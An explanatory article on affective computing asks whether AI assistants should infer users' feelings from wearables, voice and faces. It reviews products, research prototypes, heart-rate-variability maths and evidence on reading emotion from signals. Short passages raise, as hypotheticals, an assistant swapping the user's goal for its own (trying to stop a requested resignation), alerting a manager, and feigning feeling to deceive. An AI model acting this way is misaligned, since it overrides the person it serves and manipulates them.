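# Should AI assistants sense users' physiological and emotional states?

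## What does it mean for an assistant to sense a user's state?

An AI assistant is a program, today usually a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. Most assistants work from the user's words alone. Some now also receive the sound of the user's voice, a picture of their face, or readings from a ring or watch, which all give some evidence of how the user feels. A system's estimate of that feeling is an affect inference ("affect" is psychologists' general word for feeling), and an assistant that changes its behaviour in response is affect-adaptive. Affective computing, the branch of computer science that studies such systems, dates from the mid-1990s.

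In one hypothetical case, a user asks an assistant late at night to draft a resignation email. The user wears a ring that tracks sleep and pulse, and has linked it to the assistant. The ring recorded four hours of sleep the night before and a resting pulse above the user's usual level, but the user has said nothing about being tired or upset. Without the ring's data, the assistant would simply write the email. With it, the assistant could write the same email, write a gentler one, suggest sleeping on it, or ask whether something has happened. Whether it should do any of these depends partly on what the ring's data is evidence of.

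### Emotion, mood and stress

An affective state, such as an emotion, a mood or stress, is how a person feels at a given time. Researchers disagree about almost every definition in this area, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they broadly agree that affective states have a valence, meaning they are pleasant or unpleasant. Many add a second scale, arousal, which runs from calm or sleepy to activated. James Russell's *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (2003) uses the two scales as the axes of a map and treats a person's raw feeling at any moment as a point on it. Fury is unpleasant and high in arousal, while exhaustion can be just as unpleasant but is low in arousal.

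Textbooks usually define an emotion as an immediate response to an event or a thought. It is normally about something, such as a user's fury at a manager. A mood is more diffuse, lasts longer and often has no obvious trigger. A user may have felt low for weeks, for example. The 1980 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual compared emotions to weather and moods to climate. The World Health Organization's *Stress* (2026) defines stress as a state of worry or mental tension caused by a difficult situation. Tiredness is harder to classify, and some researchers count it as an affective state but not as an emotion. Four hours' sleep bears more directly on tiredness than on the other states.

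In Russell's account, people feel their state but have no direct access to what caused it, so they look for a cause and may pick the wrong one. A person who has slept badly can feel wretched and conclude that their job is unbearable. Or the job may really be unbearable and have caused the bad night. The request for a resignation email could be identical in both cases, and researchers dispute how far any bodily reading could distinguish them.

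### Four channels, and how far the user controls them

Evidence of a user's state can come from text, voice, the face and eyes, or bodily signals measured by a wearable device. Users have the most control over text, because they choose each word, can delete a bitter sentence before sending it, and can state a feeling outright. When they speak, they still choose their words but have less control over pitch, pace and voice quality. This is why a listener can hear fear in someone who insists they are confident, an example from Rosalind Picard's technical report *Affective Computing* (1995), one of the founding texts of the field.

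People only partly control what their faces show. They can smile on purpose, but Picard cites neurological patients with one side of the face paralysed who raise only one side of the mouth when a doctor asks them to smile, yet smile with both sides at a good joke. Deliberate and felt expressions seem to use separate nerve pathways. A camera close enough to the eyes can also measure pupil width, which people can't control at will.

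Bodily signals are the hardest for users to control. A physiological signal is a measurement of the body, such as heart rate, skin temperature or skin conductance (which rises with sweat). Many rings and watches also report heart-rate variability, how much the time between heartbeats varies, as a rough sign of strain or recovery. Picard thought that someone with a perfect poker face could not also perfect a "poker body", because a nervous person may steady their voice and still have clammy hands. The user with the ring cannot lower their pulse at will. They can take the ring off or unlink it, but that is much cruder control than choosing their words. The pulse also rises for reasons unrelated to feeling, such as exercise.

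### Measuring, inferring, adapting, storing

Sensing and responding to a user's state involves several steps, and it is possible to permit one and refuse the next. A ring measures the user's pulse. A system infers a state from the measurements, such as distress. The assistant adapts its reply. The company may then store the inference, so that next month's conversation starts from a note that this user gets distressed at night. Carson Reynolds and Picard made similar distinctions in 2004, in work that Yuksel summarises for students in *Ethics and Affective Computing*. On their account, a designer makes separate ethical decisions about which emotions a system will recognise, who can see the results and how to use them, and users want control over all of these.

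Measuring a user's body is easily confused with inferring the user's state, because both can use the same data. *Physiological Data* (2024) gives the example of heart-rate variability, which by itself indicates little more than cardiovascular health. Combined with a person's browsing, it can help estimate how that person feels about what is on the screen. Similarly, a sleep chart shows that a user slept badly, but an assistant that also receives a request for a resignation email might use the chart to infer the user's state of mind. A user who agreed to sleep tracking has not obviously agreed to have the data combined with their requests.

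The part of an assistant that adapts to a user's state can also be separate from the part that infers it. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent prototype of a voice assistant, built at Columbia University, in which separate modules each turn a face, a set of bodily signals or a typed description into two numbers between −1 and 1, one for valence and one for arousal. The language model receives those numbers in its prompt, alongside the user's speech, but doesn't process the face or bodily signals itself.

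Removing the numbers does not stop the model from inferring the user's state, however. During training, Dindar and colleagues withheld the numbers from a third of the emotionally marked examples so that the model would learn to detect feeling from the speech itself. Unlinking a ring is therefore not enough to produce a non-sensed mode, in which the assistant still works but receives no signals and no instruction to infer the user's state.

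Storage is a separate choice because an inference is a different sort of record from a measurement. A user can confirm or dispute a figure of four hours' sleep, but "distressed, considering resignation" is a judgement, and it may stay on record after the night that prompted it. Oura, which makes a ring of this kind, offers a chatbot that stores what users choose to tell it as "Memories". These are mostly facts, such as a recent knee operation, and users can review them in the app's settings. Users would need at least as much access to a stored guess about their feelings.

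### What an assistant can change

The mildest adaptation is a change of tone. The assistant writes the email as asked and puts kinder words around it. To teach their model this, Dindar and colleagues generated 500 emotionally neutral queries and paired each with twelve answers, one per emotion. The reply to the same question then depends on the state that the two numbers indicate.

The assistant could also change its timing. It could draft the email now and propose sending it in the morning, or it could have spoken up earlier in the evening, before the user asked for anything. Or it could change the content, by writing a draft that leaves room for a talk with the manager or by adding a remark about notice periods and the short night. In 1995, Picard gave the example of a computer piano teacher that offers harder exercises to a pupil who is playing well and enjoying it, and slows down when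 it detects frustration together with many mistakes.

Sensing a user's state could also change the assistant's goal, which is a more fundamental change. If a user asks for a resignation email, an assistant that has inferred distress might try instead to calm the user or prevent the resignation. Picard's piano teacher has a goal of this sort built in, since it tries to maximise the pupil's pleasure and interest and to minimise distress. But some management of mood is part of the good teaching a pupil comes for, while a user who asks for an email has not asked for it.

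Escalation means involving another person. The assistant might suggest calling a friend or, at the extreme, contact someone itself. *The workplace learns to feel*, Brodsky's article for IBM, describes work by the computer scientist Aniket Bera at Purdue University, including an idea for a tool that would flag signs of emotional exhaustion across teams and alert a manager. In the resignation case, that manager may well be the person the user is about to email.

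Users will notice some of these changes, such as a suggestion to wait until morning, and miss others, such as a softer tone or a draft that leaves out the word "immediately". If nobody has told them that the assistant is adapting to the ring's data, this is hidden sensing.

### From Picard's proposal to the products of 2026

*Affective Computing* (Picard, 1997) gives the field's standard definition, which is computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". The earlier technical report had the same phrase without "deliberately", so the book explicitly made changing people's feelings on purpose part of the subject, along with reading them.

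Picard argued that computers that work with people should be able to recognise emotion because it is an important part of reasoning. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had studied patients with frontal-lobe damage who felt too little and spent inordinate amounts of time on decisions that other people make easily. Some of the hardware in Picard's 1995 report now looks familiar, such as a "ring mouse", then a new device, which Picard suggested might pick up skin conductivity, temperature and pulse. A computer could combine these signals to identify an emotional state. Picard also wanted any computer that reads emotions to show the user what it is reading, which would rule out hidden sensing.

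Picard was at first fairly relaxed about the dangers. The report suggested that the worst result of machines that recognise and induce emotion might be malicious manipulation, and that cinema, marketing and politics already manipulated emotion. The book promised a chapter on ethical concerns. MIT News' *Picard lecture explores computers' affective potential* reports that the worries discussed at the lecture marking the book's publication included invasion of privacy and computers that might learn to feign feeling to deceive people.

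Nearly thirty years later, companies sell rings and watches that send data to an AI model, though mainly for health. The closest product to the resignation case is a link between the Oura ring and Alexa+, Amazon's voice assistant. Amazon's *Manage Your Oura Experience on Alexa+* lists the data shared: sleep, readiness (Oura's daily score for recovery), activity, heart rate and blood oxygen. Amazon stores the data encrypted in its cloud and uses them to personalise the experience and improve its services. It describes the link as a preview feature, which only the main holder of an Amazon account can set up. The list doesn't include feelings, but an assistant could start to infer them from heart rate and sleep.

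Oura's own chatbot, Advisor, comes a little closer to sensing emotion. Oura describes it as a large language model that turns a member's data, including stress, sleep, activity and readiness, into guidance. A ring can't measure stress as directly as it measures a pulse, so the stress data Advisor uses are already an inference. Advisor can also take a supportive, mentoring or goal-oriented tone, as Android Central's *Oura rolls out its AI-powered coach* explains, but the user picks it.

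Google's rival product, Health Coach, runs on its Gemini model and works with Fitbit and Pixel watches. Google presents it as a fitness trainer, sleep coach and wellness adviser. More than 500,000 people gave feedback during a public preview that ran from October 2025 to May 2026, and Google (2026) says it wanted the product to understand users as well as track them. TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* reports that many users had wanted to get rid of the coach. Those who now hide it are in effect accepting the tracking without the advice.

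Research prototypes do more to sense emotion. A University of Ottawa team has built UbiMyTherapist, which combines heart-rate variability, tone of voice and written text with a profile of the user's medical and psychological history. The Next Web's *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* describes a reactive mode, which waits for the user to make contact, and a proactive mode, which watches for distress and steps in unasked. The team evaluated only the reactive mode, with 24 participants, and still plans to make the system respond to a smartwatch in real time.

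Research on language-model tools that help people track or manage their feelings has grown quickly. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 45 studies, 25 of them from 2025 and 13 from the first half of 2026. Most of the tools rely on text, and those that take in bodily signals tend to turn them into words before passing them to the model.

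Supporters argue that sensing could help when people don't say what they feel. Someone under stress may be unable to name the feeling or ask for help, and the Ottawa team wants to fill that gap. Dindar and colleagues add that everyday speech often gives only weak or ambiguous signs of emotion. Therapy is also expensive and hard to get, while an assistant is available at any hour. Some of the objections come from people who build these systems. Bera told Brodsky that machines may misread signals, especially across cultures and in neurodivergent people, and may produce "empathy theater", a convincing show of care with no understanding behind it. Magy Seif El-Nasr, who studies emotion and teamwork at the University of California, Santa Cruz, warned of overreliance and isolation. Others worry about privacy, since readings that look harmless today may reveal more later, or worry that a company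 that can tell when people are vulnerable will use that knowledge to steer them. Sensing may also be unnecessary. Picard (1999) conceded in *Affective Computing for HCI* that not every computer has to attend to emotion and that some work well without adapting to anyone. A user who wants an email written may want that kind of tool.

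## How does a bodily signal change what an assistant says?

Suppose the ring in the resignation case also measures heart-rate variability, and the assistant receives the result. A light sensor picks up the pulse. Software times the gaps between beats, calculates how much they vary and compares the result with the user's past values. Another program may then infer a state such as stress. The language model receives the reading or the inference as text, and its reply changes. Errors can enter at every step, and later steps rarely correct them.

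### From light to heartbeats

Rings and most watches measure the pulse optically. A small lamp shines light into the skin and a detector beside it measures how much comes back. *Optical Biosensors* explains that blood absorbs light, so less returns when a heartbeat pushes more blood into the finger. Each heartbeat therefore produces a wave in the signal, and software measures the time between matching points on successive waves, such as their peaks.

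An electrocardiogram (ECG), the standard medical method, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes instead. A pulse takes time to travel from the heart to the finger, and that time depends on the state of the blood vessels, so the gaps between pulses can differ slightly from the gaps between heartbeats. Movement and a loose fit also distort the optical signal. In *Accuracy of Photoplethysmography-Derived Pulse Rate Variability Compared with Electrocardiography-Derived Heart Rate Variability*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled eight comparisons of the measure used below. On average, the optical result differed from the ECG result by a small amount, about a fifth of a standard deviation. But most of the participants were resting under controlled conditions. People wear rings during sleep, stress and daily life, and Xu and colleagues warn against applying the figure to those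 settings.

### Calculating the variability

Five successive intervals between heartbeats might last 812, 790, 835, 801 and 828 milliseconds. They average about 813 milliseconds, a pulse of 74 beats a minute. The differences between successive intervals are −22, 45, −34 and 27 milliseconds. The usual measure of short-term variability is the root mean square of these differences, which is the square root of the average of their squares.

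√[(484 + 2,025 + 1,156 + 729) ÷ 4] = √1,098.5 ≈ 33 milliseconds

Five beats last only four seconds, and no real system should rely on so few. *An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* (Shaffer and Ginsberg, 2017) gives the conventional minimum as five minutes, or about 370 beats at this pulse. Some researchers have proposed windows as short as ten seconds, but Shaffer and Ginsberg call such short recordings controversial substitutes for longer ones.

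A single mistimed beat distorts a short recording more than a long one. If the software places the beat between the second and third intervals 40 milliseconds too early, those intervals become 750 and 875, and the variability jumps from 33 to 80 milliseconds. Over five minutes, one such error has much less effect, but two can still distort the result significantly, so software has to discard doubtful beats. Liang, Yilmaz and Soon (2024), in *Deriving Accurate Nocturnal Heart Rate, rMSSD and Frequency HRV*, split nights of Oura data into five-minute segments and compared the results when they required 80%, 50% or 30% of the intervals in a segment to be valid.

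### Is 33 milliseconds low?

Heart rate variability differs from person to person, so systems compare each reading with the user's own baseline. It falls with age and differs between men and women until about 50, according to *Factors influencing heart rate variability* (Sammito, Thielmann and Böckelmann, 2024). It also rises during the night and drops in the morning, so systems should compare a reading with others from the same time of day. If a user's readings average 45 milliseconds with a standard deviation (their typical spread around that average) of 8, a new reading of 33 is 12 milliseconds below average, or 1.5 standard deviations (12 ÷ 8).

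A reading this low is unusual but not rare. If the user's readings follow a bell curve, one at least this low will turn up by chance about one day in 15.

The 12-millisecond drop is also about as large as the sensor's error. In *Assessment of Physiological Signals from Photoplethysmography Sensors Compared to an Electrocardiogram Sensor*, 25 healthy volunteers wore optical and ECG devices for ten days of ordinary life, and the optical readings of heart rate variability were off by 6 to 15 milliseconds on average. Errors were larger during activity than at rest. If a ring is off by the same amount in the same direction every night, its readings can still be compared with the baseline, which contains the same error. But if the error changes from night to night, a 12-millisecond drop may be noise.

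The reading of a raised resting pulse is better evidence. The user's pulse probably was raised, though the reading doesn't show why. *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* (Dial, Hollander and colleagues, 2025) checked five wearables against an ECG over 536 nights, and two generations of the Oura ring got resting heart rate wrong by less than 2% on average.

Even a real drop in variability has many possible causes. Stress lowers it, but Sammito and colleagues also list exercise, alcohol, smoking, heat and noise. *Heart Rate Variability Applications in Strength and Conditioning* adds acute sickness, dehydration and poor sleep. *Which psychosocial job demands matter most for parasympathetic heart rate variability?* adjusts for caffeine because it can affect variability too. The user's reading of 33 milliseconds could come from dread of seeing the manager tomorrow,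 a hard run, coffee after dinner or a cold.

Four hours' sleep may have caused the low variability. If so, an assistant that treats the two as separate evidence of distress would be counting one bad night twice.

### Skin conductance and a laboratory label

So far the system has only detected that a number is lower than usual. To infer that the user is stressed, many research systems add more signals and train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones.

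A common addition is skin conductance, which a wristband measures by passing a tiny current between two electrodes on the skin. Sweat is salty and carries the current better than dry skin. The nerves that control the sweat glands belong to the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action. A fright usually produces a short peak in conductance within a few seconds, on top of a slowly drifting level. A hot room or a flight of stairs also makes people sweat. The signal is a better measure of arousal than of valence, since people sweat when thrilled as well as when frightened.

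For years, the standard source of labelled examples was WESAD (Wearable Stress and Affect Detection), a dataset that Philip Schmidt and colleagues released in 2018. Fifteen volunteers wore sensors while they sat quietly, watched funny clips and went through a stress test that involved public speaking and mental arithmetic. The researchers labelled each stretch of data with the condition in which they recorded it. During training, a classifier predicts the label from a stretch of pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature data, and the training algorithm adjusts the classifier's weights when the prediction is wrong. After many rounds, the classifier can label recordings from people who were not in the training data.

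When such a classifier outputs "stressed", it means that the signals resemble those of volunteers giving a speech in a laboratory. The label does not show whether those volunteers felt stressed. Some newer datasets use people's own ratings. In *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, Al Ghoul (2026) recorded 31 participants in virtual reality and had them report how they felt.

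### EmLLM: a label in the prompt

The simplest way to connect a classifier to an assistant is to write the classifier's output into the prompt. *Integrating Physiological Data with Large Language Models for Empathic Human-AI Interaction* (Dongre, Behravan and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system, EmLLM, that did this. A smartwatch recorded the wearer's pulse, skin conductance and skin temperature through the working day, and a classifier trained on WESAD labelled the data "stressed" or "not stressed". The "not stressed" category included both volunteers who had sat quietly and those who had watched funny clips. On WESAD, the classifier was right 85% of the time.

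The user talked at the end of the day to a chatbot whose prompt contained the predicted stress level and instructions to behave like a trained psychologist. The language model received the prediction and the user's words but not the measurements, so it could not detect when the "stress" coincided with a climb up the stairs. The chatbot also opened by telling users how stressed they had been, so when the prediction was wrong, the whole conversation was based on that error.

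Eight doctoral students tried the system. The 2024 paper described its stress predictions as consistent with a questionnaire that the students filled in before and after work. But a later dissertation, *Investigating the Use of Physiological and Behavioral Signals* (Dongre, 2025), compared the predictions and questionnaires for each student and found that they matched for only four of the eight. The classifier labeled the other four stressed when their questionnaires indicated otherwise.

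Eight people are too few for a reliable error rate, and the questionnaire is a weak measure of stress. It recorded the change between morning and evening, so a student who had a dreadful lunchtime and recovered would count as "not stressed". Still, accuracy was near chance, far below 85%, even under favourable conditions. The researchers had asked the students to avoid coffee, tobacco and strenuous exercise, and ordinary users won't.

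Other errors were unrelated to sensing. All the students complained that the chatbot sometimes started talking in Spanish, probably because its training data included Spanish conversations.

### Sympatheia: two numbers

Sympatheia, the Columbia voice assistant, adds two numbers to the prompt alongside the user's speech, one for valence and one for arousal, whereas EmLLM passes on a label. Dindar and colleagues trained Sympatheia's model to associate each region of the valence-arousal map with a certain kind of reply, using about 18,000 synthetic exchanges that one model wrote and another voiced.

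The numbers come from a calculation that can go wrong in an interesting way. Dindar and colleagues gave each of twelve emotions a fixed position, chosen partly by judgement. "Anxious" sits at a valence of −0.40 and an arousal of 0.65, and "sad" at −0.75 and −0.65. A classifier for, say, heart signals gives each emotion a probability, and the system takes the weighted average of the positions. Suppose that it gives anxiety 60% and sadness 40%:

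Valence = 0.6 × (−0.40) + 0.4 × (−0.75) = −0.54

Arousal = 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × (−0.65) = 0.13

Dindar and colleagues argue that averaging preserves uncertainty and avoids forcing a mixed state into a single category. But the closest of the twelve positions to this result is "frustrated", at −0.80 and 0.35, which the classifier did not predict. The language model receives only the average, so it cannot distinguish a prediction split between two emotions from a confident prediction of something in between. In the training data, anxious users get reassurance and concrete information, sad users get comfort, and frustrated users get sympathy followed by practical help, so the user who wants to resign could get a reply suited to a frustration that no sensor detected.

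Dindar and colleagues tested the sensing by having another AI model score replies from 1 to 5 for how well they suited the user's emotion. Replies scored about 1.8 without any cue about the emotion, about 2.7 with an estimate from heart signals or skin conductance, and 3.6 with either facial expressions or written descriptions in which people stated what they felt.

These gains are easy to overinterpret. The researchers took the bodily signals from existing datasets and paired them with unrelated, neutral spoken questions, so the heart signal and the question came from different people. The score also measured whether replies addressed the emotion, not whether they helped anyone.

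A separate test added random errors to the two numbers. With no error, replies scored 4.32. Errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, cut this to 3.79, and errors five times as large cut it to 3.30. Dindar and colleagues see this as tolerance of sensing errors. The scores never collapsed, but about half the total loss came with the smallest errors.

### EmBot: an alert that starts the conversation

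EmLLM waits until the end of the day and Sympatheia waits for the user to speak, but EmBot, a phone app paired with a wearable, uses sensor readings to time the conversation. When the system detects stress, it notifies the user, who can confirm the detection, reject it or add context before the chat begins (Dongre, Neupane and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management*).

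The language model receives the detected event, the user's response to it and a history of events and chats. It also has instructions to look for signs of stress in the conversation. Dongre adds that EmBot checks for stress every 15 to 20 minutes, which is 48 to 64 checks in a 16-hour waking day, and sends at most ten notifications.

A false alarm in EmLLM skews a conversation that would have happened anyway, whereas in EmBot it interrupts someone who wasn't stressed. EmBot's user can at least correct a false alarm before the model replies. They can't correct a missed event, because the app stores "not stressed" results without notifying them. Users may not want help even when the detection is correct. In an earlier trial that Dongre reports, two researchers tested a similar combination of smartwatch and chatbot on themselves, and wanted help with only 22 of the 98 stress events they had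 confirmed.

Nobody yet knows how often EmBot's alerts would be right. Dongre and colleagues used simulated stress events to show the app to 15 mental health experts, because they wanted opinions on the design rather than a test of the detector. Some experts wanted the chatbot to explain why it had spoken up, for instance by mentioning a raised heart rate, and one wanted users to be able to ask whether heart rate or movement had triggered the message. To answer that question truthfully, the model would need the underlying reading as well as the word "stressed".

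In the resignation case, EmBot might have sent an alert at nine in the evening, long before the user thought of writing to anyone. If the user had dismissed the alert, the assistant would at least have had a record of the user's own view when the user made the request.

### Why a summary usually works better than raw numbers

A designer who wants to give the model more than a label could include every interval between heartbeats, only the variability figure ("33 milliseconds"), or a statement that variability is about a quarter below this user's average. A language model generates its reply piece by piece, and the probability of each piece depends on all the text it has been given so far. The wording of one line about the user's heart can therefore affect the whole email.

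At 74 beats a minute, a heart produces about 106,000 intervals between beats a day, and an optical sensor that takes 31 readings a second produces 2.7 million readings. *SensorLM* (2025) argues that language models excel at text but struggle with such long, continuous streams. They process digits as fragments of text and can make mistakes when averaging thousands of numbers, which a few lines of ordinary code can do correctly every time. A single value such as "33 milliseconds" is short enough for a model to process, but it can't be interpreted without a baseline. For these reasons, *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses code to compare about 160 ring measurements a day with the user's usual levels and turn them into plain statements of how far each has moved.

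The evidence for this preference is weaker than its popularity suggests. Shimgekar and colleagues assert that language models handle raw numbers poorly, but they don't test this. By contrast, *LLM-Enhanced Wearables for Comprehensible Health Guidance in LMICs* (2026) puts raw optical readings straight into a prompt and asks the model to work out heart rate, blood oxygen and activity. The paper suggests that broad training may let models interpret such waveforms directly, but concedes that how they do so is unclear.

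Another option is to train a model on sensor data. *MotionTeller* (Zhang, Pillai and colleagues, 2025) did this with 54,383 pairs of movement recordings and written descriptions. Its model's summaries scored a modest 7% higher than those from prompting alone on a measure of word overlap. An assistant that can write and run code may not need special training, because it can calculate the baseline instead of estimating it from a column of figures.

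Summaries can also mislead. Shimgekar and colleagues label changes of less than 5% as stable and report larger ones as increases or decreases. For a user whose variability averages 45 milliseconds, 5% is just over 2 milliseconds, well below the errors of 6 to 15 milliseconds that optical sensors showed in daily life. The model could then discuss a change that never happened. In the resignation case, a more careful summary would report that variability is about a quarter below the user's average after four hours of sleep, that the gap is within the sensor's usual error, and that the cause is unknown. An assistant given that summary would have little reason to do anything except write the email.

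## Can signals show what a person feels?

Even a perfect sensor would not fully show what a person feels. A ring might time every heartbeat exactly, and a camera might record every facial movement, without showing whether a user who wants to resign is furious, frightened or just tired. Psychologists have argued for about a century over how much faces and bodies reveal about feelings.

### What a valid reading requires

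An assistant that infers distress from a raised pulse is reasoning from an effect back to one of its possible causes. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) calls this a reverse inference and sets four conditions for it. The signal must be reliable, meaning that people in the state usually produce it, and specific, meaning that people in other states usually don't. Both must hold across different people, cultures and settings. Researchers also need independent evidence that the people they tested were in the state, because otherwise they are only checking one guess against another.

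A signal can be much more common in one state than in others and still be a poor guide to that state. Suppose a user scowls in 25 of 100 moments when they are angry, and in 50 of 1,000 moments when they are concentrating, confused or have indigestion. Scowling is five times as likely when the user is angry, but two-thirds of the scowls occur when they are not.

To judge the evidence, Barrett and colleagues adapted a rough scale from earlier researchers. The evidence for a link is strong if the expected signal appears in 70% to 90% of cases, moderate at 40% to 69%, and weak at 20% to 39%.

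### How often do angry people scowl?

Barrett and colleagues used these conditions to test what they call the common view, that people smile when happy, frown when sad and scowl when angry, and that others can therefore tell how they feel from their faces. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The review is more persuasive because its authors did not all start from the same position. Lisa Feldman Barrett and Ralph Adolphs have debated what emotions are, including in a dialogue they published with Mlodinow. Adolphs and another author, Seth Pollak, had also taken the common view for granted in earlier studies, which the group calls a mistake in the review.

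The best figures come from a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. Researchers in such studies typically show people something meant to provoke an emotion, such as a film clip, and record their facial expressions. On average, the expected expression appeared in only 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% across individual emotions. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the two shared about a tenth of their variation (0.31 squared).

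Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry. Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35%, but that figure includes people who made only some of the movements of a scowl. By either figure, most angry people don't scowl, and may instead cry, smile or widen their eyes.

Most studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion, so there is no overall figure for specificity. But people can fake even the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, and which researchers long regarded as a sign of genuine happiness. So an observer can't reliably tell deliberate smiles from felt ones, even if the two use separate nerve pathways, as Picard's patients suggested.

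Better cameras would not make scowling a reliable sign of anger. Even a system that detected every scowl would miss the three in four angry people who don't scowl, and it would wrongly count people who scowl because of a stomach ache. Detecting facial movements is also harder outside the laboratory. In a 2017 contest, 38 algorithms tried to detect them in everyday images, and their accuracy fell below 83%, compared with about 90% or more for the best systems on posed laboratory pictures. Current systems probably do better.

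### The case for regularities in the face

Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner responded in the same journal. They accepted that expressions don't match six emotions one to one, but argued that faces are still meaningful and that researchers have studied them too narrowly. They proposed measuring the face together with the voice, head and body, which might show that a particular smile expresses embarrassment.

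Later, similar work uses far more data. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports an experiment across North America, Europe and Japan that produced 45,231 videos of people's reactions. It identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. A neural network then measured 36 facial movements and actions in each video, such as a hand over the face, to determine which of them made up each dimension. These dimensions are much more flexible than a scheme of six fixed faces, and the results are good evidence that faces carry some information about feelings.

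With tens of thousands of videos, researchers can detect a pattern that is real on average but too faint to identify what any particular person feels. Such a pattern is weaker evidence that an assistant can read one person's face than that expressions and feelings are related on average. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) goes further in its objection. It counts Cowen and Keltner among those who treat emotions as natural types, each with its own signals, which context merely adjusts. Barrett argues that context does much more than this. For example, a woman in a photograph seems to be screaming in terror, but the full picture shows Serena Williams just after beating Venus Williams at the 2008 US Open.

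Both camps expect some variation, so they disagree mainly about how much a theory of distinct expressions can tolerate. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* suggests that there is a lot. It reports that actors posing in response to detailed scenarios portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with even moderate reliability and specificity. Fear's inclusion is odd because, in an earlier and smaller pooled analysis of spontaneous expressions, it was the only emotion whose expected face appeared no more often than chance. The wide-eyed fear face may be partly a convention that actors and audiences share.

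### Can the body do better?

A person's pulse can be an ambiguous sign of what they feel, even though they can't fake it the way they can fake a facial expression.

The autonomic nervous system, which runs the body's automatic functions, controls the heart, sweat glands and pupils. If each emotion had its own pattern of autonomic activity, a wristband could in principle identify the emotion. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) looked for such patterns by pooling 202 laboratory studies in which researchers provoked emotions in healthy adults, for instance with films, and measured the bodily response.

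People's bodies did respond, with about 59% of the autonomic measures increasing on average across the emotions. But the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another, and the same emotion often went with different changes in different studies. How the studies provoked the emotion, such as with films or imagined scenes, explained little of that variation. Barrett and colleagues note, for example, that skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same in anger.

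Sylvia Kreibig's 2010 review of autonomic activity in emotion was more favourable to the idea that different emotions produce distinct bodily patterns. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* reports that certain combinations of bodily signals appeared more often while healthy older adults watched some emotional clips than others. All the participants watched the clips in the same order, though, so tiredness or the order itself may have influenced the result.

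The two sets of findings can be reconciled. Barrett and colleagues point out that individual studies often find patterns that distinguish emotions, but other studies don't find the same patterns, even with the same methods and stimuli. A classifier could therefore be accurate on one laboratory's volunteers and fail on other people. EmLLM's stress classifier may be a small example, since it did much better on its laboratory dataset than on the students who tried it.

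Arousal is easier to detect than the kind of emotion because it is closer to what sensors measure. Siegel and colleagues favour the theory that autonomic changes prepare the body for whatever it is doing or about to do. Someone about to shout, run or celebrate needs a faster heartbeat. Fury and joy differ largely in what has happened and how the person interprets it, and a sweat sensor doesn't measure either.

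According to earlier research summarised in *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, skin conductance and pupil width are more specific to arousal, while heart rate and facial muscle activity are more specific to valence. Outside the laboratory, valence is harder to infer from heart rate. Eiko Fried, a psychologist at Leiden University, points out in Universiteit Leiden's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025) that a faster heartbeat could mean a person is afraid, excited, stressed or sexually aroused.

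Siegel and colleagues left valence and arousal for a separate report, so their result does not count against systems that estimate only these two. Sympatheia outputs valence and arousal, but it derives them from guesses at named emotions, so it still depends on the harder task of identifying those emotions.

### Three months with a smartwatch

Laboratory emotions are brief and staged, so a better test for an assistant is whether a commercial device tracks how people feel in ordinary life. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of this kind, reported in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (2025). Students at Dutch universities and colleges wore a Garmin watch for 85 days and answered four short surveys a day on their phones, rating statements such as "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. Every three minutes, the watch calculated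 a stress score between 0 and 100 from heart rate, heart-rate variability and movement. It also produced a "body battery" score, meant to show the wearer's remaining energy.

Siepe and colleagues averaged the watch's scores over the half hour around each survey and compared them with the student's answers. They looked at changes within each person, so a student who always gives high ratings would not distort the result. The table shows the associations they found, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

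| What students reported | What the watch estimated | Students analysed | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | Stress score | 730 | 0.026 |
| Tiredness | Body battery | 781 | −0.082 |
| Sleep quality | Hours of sleep | 709 | 0.26 |

The figure for tiredness should be negative, because a fuller battery should mean a less tired student. The figure for stress is close to zero. When students rated their stress one point higher, the watch's score rose by about half a point out of 100. For a substantial number of students, the watch tended to show more stress when they felt less.

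Time of day mattered far more. At the same level of reported stress, the watch's score was almost 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning. If an assistant checked the score when the user asked for a resignation email in the evening, it would probably find a higher score than at breakfast, however the user felt. Comparing evenings only with other evenings would remove that error, but it would not make the score a good guide to feelings, because Siepe and colleagues had already allowed for time of day when they arrived at 0.026.

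The result also held across 15 combinations of time window (from 15 minutes to four hours) and timing (before, around or after the survey). The stress score never rose by more than 0.67 points for each extra point of reported stress.

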